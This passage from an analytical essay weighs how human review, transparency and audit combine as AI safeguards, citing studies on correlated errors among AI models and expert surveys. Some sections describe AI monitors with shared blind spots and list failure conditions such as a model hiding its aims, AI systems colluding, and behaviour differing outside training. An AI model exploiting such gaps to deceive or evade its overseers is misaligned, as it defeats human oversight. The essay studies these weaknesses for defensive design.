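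Advocates of the voting method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate accounts of their work. They had concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

A repeat with AI coding agents supports both parts of that conclusion. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave agents the original specification and tested the 48 resulting programs a million times. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. An average trio would have failed less than once if failures had been independent.

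Voting therefore removed two-thirds of the failures, a worthwhile gain, but it would have removed nearly all of them if the failures had been independent. In a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

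These experiments are only a partial guide to human oversight, transparency and audit. The programs all did the same job, whereas a recruiter and an auditor do different jobs, so their failures should overlap less. But Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A recruiter and an auditor who both rely on the provider's manual may fail together for a similar reason.

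### AI models that check other AI models

The evidence on shared failure applies most directly when one AI model checks another, as in the classifier that now approves commands in Claude Code. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For *k* judges, a standard statistical formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

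*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. By the same measure, the votes of human annotators were worth about four to six independent votes, depending on the set of questions. The comparison slightly favours people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

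A correlation of 0.39 is close to the 0.44 in the foreign-degree example, so the 10% blind spot in that example is a plausible assumption for AI checkers.

Buying the second model from another company may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs among 15 models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The benefit is limited because, as the formula shows, two inaccurate models will accept many of the same false claims even if their errors are uncorrelated, and because a less correlated partner may also be less accurate.

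Large panels can also fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of models predict. When Chen gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 5.2% of them, compared with a predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but it fits the earlier example of layers that look harmless in pairs. On the legal test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

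The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and also that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

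Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each employer ranked the applicants with an AI model and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers picked their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer therefore can't count on the next employer's model to rank them higher. The 20% isn't an error rate, though, because some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable for the job.

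People may therefore be more useful as a second layer than their accuracy suggests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the typical figure between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose an AI checker misses 20% of the hiring tool's errors, and the employer can add one of two further checkers:

| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Errors that both miss |
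|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI model | 15% | 0.5 | 51 |
| A recruiter | 30% | 0.1 | 39 |

The recruiter misses twice as many errors as the second model but is the better addition. The correlations in the table are only illustrative, since these studies compared models with models and people with people. A very weak reviewer adds little, even if independent. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers who let through 86% of dangerous commands added almost nothing to the classifier.

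### Techniques that share their weaknesses

For the most capable models, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for giving AI systems safe aims with seven conditions that could defeat them. The three techniques that are cheapest to add to current models are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. All three could fail if:

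- capabilities jump suddenly or far beyond the supervisor's;
- the model learns early to hide its aims;
- judging a task is no easier than doing it;
- narrow retraining causes bad behaviour in general;
- the model behaves differently outside training.

The only difference is that training on human ratings isn't vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. A developer that used all three would appear to have three layers, but one cause could defeat them all. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate between AI systems with direct changes to a model's internal representations, because those two share only one weakness.

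Dung and Mai's classification is based on reasoning, not an experiment, and the reasoning is sometimes uncertain. For example, their table rates a technique called iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but their text suggests it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so their results don't show that oversight, transparency and audit share weaknesses. They consider some of these measures promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques in the classification. Their method of listing what could defeat each safeguard and looking for repeats can still be applied to oversight, transparency and audit.

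### What the recruiter, the manual and the auditor have in common

For the three safeguards in the hiring case, such a list turns up at least three repeats:

| Shared cause | Effect on the recruiter | Effect on published information | Effect on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's documentation is wrong | Looks for the wrong errors | Repeats the mistake | Checks the tool against the wrong description |
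| Everyone relies on the same tests | Practises on unrepresentative cases | Gives an error rate that is too low | Repeats the test and confirms the figure |
| The model's reasoning is hidden or misleading | Accepts a plausible reason for a bad decision | Explains the decision wrongly | Can't tell why the model did well |

Suppose the provider's test applications include nobody with a foreign degree. The provider measures and publishes a 5% error rate, the auditor reruns the test and gets 5%, and the recruiter trains on examples from the same set. The employer now has three reassuring pieces of evidence that all come from one source. At little extra cost, the auditor could draw a fresh sample from the employer's own applicants, so that the audit would not depend on the provider's test set.

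Being able to see a model's reasoning matters more for advanced AI agents than for a hiring tool, whose decisions a person can check against the application. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents all depend on the ability to oversee the model. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

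An employer can test whether its recruiter shares the tool's blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes comparing a checker's miss rate on a system's own errors with its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If the recruiter misses 40% of the tool's real errors but 20% of errors the employer invented, the ratio is 2, and the recruiter and the tool tend to fail together. Testing with only invented errors would halve the recruiter's apparent miss rate, so it is better to plant real errors that an earlier audit found.

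Ghanem also argues that separate ownership no longer guarantees independent judgement. An outside auditor that uses the same AI model as the provider to read applications may be financially independent and still miss the same errors. A person can lose independence too, by reading the model's output before forming a view.

### Explanations and credulous reviewers

Giving the recruiter the tool's reasons is a form of transparency meant to improve human oversight. The recruiter might spot a bad decision because the reason given for it is bad, but people might also find almost any reason reassuring.

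Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians in 2023. The clinicians diagnosed the causes of patients' breathing failure, sometimes with an AI's prediction alone and sometimes with an added image highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models. One of these models tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients over 80, and its images highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

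| AI's advice | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations didn't protect the clinicians from the biased model, though they didn't make them more credulous either. The 2.3-point improvement could easily be chance, and the clinicians still did much worse than they would have alone. Many of them didn't know that an AI model could be biased in this way, so they may not have understood the clue in the image.

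Other experiments are less favourable to explanations. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

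In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze, and otherwise made little difference.

This fits the mixed results better than concluding that explanations in general do or don't help. "Weak leadership potential" gives a recruiter nothing to check, but if "no degree found" links to the education section of the application, the recruiter can check it in five seconds and notice a misread certificate.

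### Second checkers and expected audits

Adding a checker can also change how carefully the first one works. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards at a nuclear site might make it less secure. An extra guard might be disloyal and help thieves get past the others. Guards may slack off because they expect someone else to act. And managers who feel safer may take more risks. Each reason has a counterpart in AI. For example, every extra auditor given a copy of a powerful model is another person who could leak it.

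Psychologists call the slacking "social loafing". In a 1979 experiment by Bibb Latané and colleagues, people wearing blindfolds and headphones were asked to shout as loudly as they could. They reached 82% of their solo volume when they believed one other person was shouting too, and 74% when they believed five others were. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies in 1993 and found a moderate effect, which shrank or disappeared when someone could evaluate each person's contribution.

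People also loaf when they share work with a machine. In 2023 Dietlind Cymek and colleagues asked 42 people to inspect images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half worked after a robot had checked the boards. The robot missed five defects. The people working after it found 3.3 of these on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups said they had tried hard, so the people working after the robot may not have noticed that their attention had slipped.

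A second check can be worthwhile despite some loafing. If the new checker misses a share *m* of errors, it reduces the total unless it multiplies the other checker's miss rate by more than

1 / *m*.

In the circuit-board experiment, people's miss rate roughly doubled, from 16% to 34%, so the robot had to catch a little over half of all defects for the pair to beat a person alone. A good AI checker can easily do that, but a careless colleague who approves everything without checking can't, and may also make the recruiter less careful.

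Whether an expected audit has the same effect probably depends on what the first checker stands to lose. A recruiter has less reason to concentrate if an appeals officer quietly corrects mistakes, and more if an auditor reports the recruiter's miss rate to the employer.

Field evidence suggests that people behave better when they expect an audit. Benjamin Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Telling villages that a government audit was certain, rather than about 4% likely, reduced the share of spending that went missing by eight percentage points. In flight simulations, Linda Skitka and colleagues likewise found that people who expected to account for their accuracy made fewer errors from trusting automation, although working in pairs didn't help. The villagers, however, were stealing or padding costs. Expecting an audit can deter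 dishonesty and laziness, but it can't help a recruiter who overlooks a foreign degree because they never learned how to assess it.

### When a disclosure needs an audit behind it

The economist Robert Townsend analysed how audits make reports credible in a 1979 model of "costly state verification". Suppose an investor lends a company €100,000, and only the company can see what it earns unless the investor pays for an inspection. In the best simple contract, the company owes a fixed sum, say €110,000. The investor inspects the books only if the company says it can't pay, and then takes whatever the company has.

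The company then gains nothing by falsely reporting a bad year, because that report triggers an inspection. The investor gets honest reports and pays for inspections only in bad years. Without the threat of inspection, the company could report a bad year every time.

A regulator can apply this by concentrating audits on claims that would benefit a liar. A borrower would gain by falsely reporting bad news, whereas the maker of a hiring tool would gain by falsely reporting good news, such as an error rate far below its competitors'. If the maker admits that its tool does badly with foreign degrees, the regulator has much less reason to spend money confirming it.

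The regulator also doesn't need to audit every claim. Let *q* be the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that the audit exposes a false figure, and *F* the penalty. Lying doesn't pay if

*q* × *d* × *F*

is greater than the profit from the lie. Suppose a false error rate brings in €100,000 of extra profit, the regulator audits one provider in five, and an audit exposes nine lies in ten. The penalty then has to exceed about €556,000. If nobody ever audits, even an enormous penalty deters only providers who fear a whistleblower.

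Some disclosures need no auditor because readers can easily check them. An employer can see whether the software holds back rejections, as the manual promises. The employer can't easily check an error rate, however, and no member of the public can check a developer's claim that its model wouldn't help build a biological weapon.

Townsend's model assumes that inspections happen as promised and reveal the truth. The Gujarat trial showed how badly the second assumption can fail when factories choose their own auditors. It may fail for claims about catastrophic risk even when the auditor is honest, because nobody yet has a test that can show whether such claims are true.

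### Which pairs help each other

Two safeguards are complements if each adds more when the other is present, and substitutes if each adds less. By this definition, even independent reviewers are substitutes when they look for the same errors, since the second has fewer left to catch. Substitutes may still be worth using together. An audit that only gives the recruiter more time is a complement, because it achieves nothing without a recruiter.

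| Pair | Relationship | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and independent audit | Complements, when readers can't check the claim themselves | Fairly strong outside AI, from the Gujarat trial and Townsend's theory; a few cases in AI |
| Human review and audit | Complements, if the audit measures the reviewers and has consequences for them | Moderate but indirect, from village roads and flight simulations |
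| Human review and explanations | Complements only if the explanation makes the answer quicker to check | Strong that explanations often fail to help; moderate on when they succeed |
| Two human reviewers | Substitutes, especially if the second sees the first one's decision | Moderate, mostly from laboratories |
| Two AI checkers | Substitutes, often close ones | Strong, from many models and tasks |
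| An AI checker and a human reviewer | Substitutes that may overlook different things | Weak on shared errors; some evidence that people relax |

The evidence is weakest for the combinations that laws increasingly require. None of these experiments varied human review, disclosure and audit together for one AI system. A large employer could test review and audit together by randomly assigning its offices to have a human reviewer, an audit of the hiring tool and any reviewers, both, or neither. Experienced recruiters could then reassess a sample of rejections from each office. If the audit prevented more wrong rejections in offices with a reviewer than in offices without one, each safeguard would be making the other more effective.

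## How experts and forecasters compare the safeguards directly

A trial of that kind needs a large employer and takes a long time. Asking experts which safeguards they expect to work is much quicker, and several research groups have done so. Their surveys compare far more measures than an experiment could, but they record opinions about the safeguards rather than how much harm each one prevented.

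### What 76 experts thought of 27 measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant survey. The researchers invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and 76 responded. The respondents considered 27 measures that developers of the largest general-purpose models could take. For each of four risks, they rated how far they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce it. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

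The table gives the share of experts who agreed somewhat or strongly, for 12 of the measures:

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias | Among the expert's ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |
| Risk assessment before release | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 53% |
| Third-party audit before release | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
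| Advanced access for vetted outside researchers | 75% | 66% | 82% | 80% | 39% |
| Whistleblower protections | 72% | 66% | 75% | 70% | 54% |
| Input and output filters | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% | 42% |
| Telling a regulator how the company makes major decisions | 67% | 61% | 67% | 61% | 32% |
| Prohibiting high-stakes uses | 61% | 46% | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Data curation | 51% | 41% | 71% | 66% | 33% |
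| Registering large training runs in advance | 42% | 32% | 46% | 34% | 18% |
| Training the model to be harmless | 37% | 37% | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Unlearning | 37% | 16% | 50% | 26% | 9% |

Transparency measures ranked far apart. Incident reporting did best overall, and many experts compared it to the reporting systems in aviation. Registering training runs with the government also gives the authorities information, but it came near the bottom. Experts may have seen more value in learning what went wrong than in knowing that a company was about to train a model. The incident reports would go to "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments", so their high score doesn't support making an error rate public.

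Outside checks, including audits and researcher access, scored well more consistently. Between 63% and 83% of experts agreed that it would help to have a third party assess how a company tests for dangerous capabilities. But they saw problems with audits, including a lack of standard test methods and the difficulty of finding independent, competent auditors. Risk assessments scored about as well as audits, but several experts warned that a developer assessing its own model has an incentive to conclude that the model can be released.

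Uuk and colleagues conclude that experts thought less of measures that rely solely on a company's internal processes, but the figures only weakly support this. Between 62% and 79% of experts agreed that devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to safety would help, which is close to the support for whistleblower protections.

### The experts' preferred combinations

Someone picking ten of the 27 measures at random would include any particular one 37% of the time. Audits (64%) and unlearning (9%) clearly differ from that rate, but many of the measures in between are too close to it to rank with confidence. Audits came first with 49 people choosing them, only seven more than chose incident reporting.

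The ranking also depends on who answered. About 22 of the 29 AI safety specialists chose audits. Of the 47 other experts, 27 chose audits and 26 chose whistleblower protections.

Some measures ranked higher when experts chose combinations than when they rated each measure alone. Prohibiting high-stakes uses came sixth among the experts' choices, despite its modest ratings. Access for outside researchers ranked lower in combinations, perhaps because experts who had already chosen an audit thought outside researchers would find many of the same faults. But Uuk and colleagues caution that such shifts may only reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey. They report how often experts chose each measure, but not which measures they chose together, so the results don't show which pair is best.

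### What the experts were asked to assume

Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and a capable regulator would supervise them. These assumptions are sensible for judging a measure's potential, but they exclude the main problems with audits. In the earlier example of a hiring tool with one serious flaw, an auditor the provider chose and paid prevented an average of 47 errors. The same audit prevents 270 if every auditor reports honestly and every provider makes the repair. An expert could reasonably give audits the top rating and still expect little from the audits that companies buy today.

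Agreement also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose all the experts are sure that one measure would prevent 20 of the hiring tool's 500 errors, while half think a second would prevent 300 and half think it would do nothing. The first could get 100% agreement and the second 50%, although the experts' average estimate for the second is 150 errors prevented.

Few of the respondents were people who would have to carry out the measures. Industry supplied 17% of the invited experts but only 8% of those who answered, or six people, while academics and people from non-profit organisations made up 80%. Three of the survey's six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. The answers could still be right, but developers might have said more about cost and about which measures slow down useful work.

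The survey's results don't rank human oversight above or below audit and transparency, mainly because none of its 27 measures is a person reviewing individual decisions. The closest is "risk-focused governance structures", which includes ethics boards and a rule that several people must authorise important steps. Those people decide whether to release a model and don't review job applications. The survey is also about developers, while the recruiter works for a deployer.

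### Whether the experts contradict the engineers

The experts' ratings seem to reverse the hierarchy of controls. The three-step method ranks information last, but incident reporting has the highest ratings in the survey. Unlearning and harmlessness training, which change the model itself, have some of the lowest.

Most of the conflict disappears because the hierarchy ranks ways of dealing with a hazard the designer already knows about, while incident reports, risk assessments and audits are ways of finding hazards. An engineer would also begin with a risk assessment and would want to hear about accidents with similar products. The information at the bottom of the hierarchy is a warning to the user, who can't redesign the product, whereas an incident report can reach a developer who can.

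The survey's instructions explain another part of the difference. Measures that depend on people's behaviour rank lower in the hierarchy, but the experts had to assume that every measure was well executed. On that assumption, the respirator in the earlier example would rank above the ventilation hood.

Experts may also have doubted that the available design measures were good enough. They described unlearning as immature and worried that a model could recover what it had unlearned. Data curation got 71% for CBRN risks but only 41% for risks to democracy, which fits later evidence that filtering removes specialised scientific knowledge better than general tendencies. Some of that evidence comes from the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, published in 2025, so experts might rate data curation higher today.

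Disagreement remains about prohibiting high-stakes uses. Of the measures on the list, this comes closest to eliminating the hazard, so an engineer would consider it early. Yet fewer than half of the experts agreed that it would reduce bias or protect democracy. They may have thought that a developer can't foresee or control every use of a general-purpose model. That objection is much weaker for a hiring tool, because its provider can remove the "reject" function.

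### Surveys that agree with everything

An earlier survey shows why it helps to make experts choose between safeguards. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and 51 replied. GovAI's *New Survey* reports that respondents rated each practice from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and on average agreed with all 50. Five practices, including risk assessments before release and third-party audits, each had 98% support.

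Because nearly all respondents supported all the practices, the survey can't guide a company that has to choose among them. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) also raises the possibility that safety-minded people were over-represented, and questions whether abstract agreement reveals much about what companies could carry out. The survey is mostly of historical value, as a record of wide support for outside audits three years before any American state required them for frontier developers.

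Two surveys suggest that experts agree more on the idea of red lines than on where to draw them. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 51–78% agreed that clear red lines set by a third party would reduce risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* reports the views of 166 experts in 2024 on the limits at which a developer should take extra precautions or stop. They generally agreed that several parties should set these thresholds, but were divided over how to set them and what role computing power should play.

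A much larger study asked how far safeguards would help, without naming any. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks within five years. The threshold was, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that organisations added no new AI-specific safeguards, and again on the assumption that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts:

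| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive pressure between developers | 17% | 7% |

The experts expected safeguards to roughly halve some of the worst risks and to leave all 24 risks at 5% or more. There is no record of past catastrophes to check these beliefs against. The description of the safeguards was also so brief that one expert may have pictured mandatory audits and another a voluntary code.

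The Delphi study is more helpful on who should act. Experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and affected people the most exposed to harm but mostly gave them only minimal or moderate responsibility. One expert argued that affected people lack the "systemic leverage" to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues add that action by deployers or users would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. This is a reason not to rely on user warnings or customers' own reviewers to prevent a catastrophe. The argument is weaker for a hiring tool, where harm arises one decision at a time and the deployer can still stop a decision before the applicant is told.

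### A forecast for two safeguards against epidemics

Forecasts can do what ratings can't, which is put a number on the risk a safeguard removes. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident. They had to estimate the chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

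| Situation | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard required developers to keep the most capable models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Based on the medians, the AI capability adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, nearly 90% of the increase.

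That figure is for both safeguards together, so it can't be used to tell which one matters more. If each independently removed about two-thirds of the added risk, a ninth would remain, which is close to the forecast. But the forecast would be the same if screening removed 90% and the protections on the models did nothing. The difference matters because a government can enforce screening at home but can't recall a model that people in other countries have already downloaded.

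The experts' record also gives some reason for caution. Most of them thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of how language models affect people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters, generalists with an excellent forecasting record, did better than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. The forecasts about the safeguards remain untested, because the trial tested only the danger.

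Neither safeguard is a form of human oversight, transparency or audit, although both would probably need an audit. Testers have to try to break a developer's protections and place suspicious orders with DNA companies to see whether the companies notice.

### Two safeguards, one outcome

Olken found in his study of Indonesian village roads that expected audits reduced missing money by eight percentage points. He also tested a rough equivalent of transparency. In randomly chosen villages, residents received hundreds of invitations to public meetings where officials had to account for their spending. On average, the invitations had little effect on missing money. They reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing building materials.

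Audits clearly did better in this comparison. The result for wages suggests that this was because villagers knew what they had been paid but couldn't easily tell how much gravel was in a road. Likewise, rejected applicants have a strong personal interest in the hiring tool's mistakes but can't easily judge its error rate, because a single rejection letter doesn't show whether the tool was wrong.

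The comparison also has limits. An audit by a government that can punish officials is stronger than most AI audits, and a public meeting differs from a published figure. The study measured theft rather than honest error.

### What a working hour buys

The survey by Uuk and colleagues doesn't include cost, which can reverse a ranking. Experts could mark a measure as "not feasible", but only on the ground that the science wasn't mature enough. At most 9% did so for any measure, and only 2% did for audits. An expert could consider the science of auditing mature enough and still know that there are too few auditors to examine every developer.

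The hiring example allows a rough comparison in working hours. The table uses the earlier assumptions: three minutes per application, a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and overturns 2% of sound decisions, and an independent auditor whose findings lead to a repair half the time.

| Use of staff time | Hours | Net errors prevented | Errors prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reviews all 10,000 applications | 500 | 110 | 0.2 |
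| A recruiter reviews the 1,000 most doubtful | 50 | 166 | 3.3 |
| An auditor reassesses a random 1,000 | 50 | 116 | 2.3 |

How the employer uses the recruiter matters more here than the choice between a recruiter and an auditor. The audit figure leaves out the work of repairing the tool, which could take far more than 50 hours. It also leaves out much of the benefit. A repair helps every employer that uses the tool and lasts until the provider changes it, whereas a recruiter has to start again with the next 10,000 applications. If ten similar employers shared one audit, each would pay for five hours and the audit would prevent about 23 errors per hour.

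Once the provider had done the test, publishing the error rate would take it perhaps a few hours. Disclosure could therefore be the safeguard that takes the least work per error prevented, but the work would be wasted if no employer changed its tool because of the figure.
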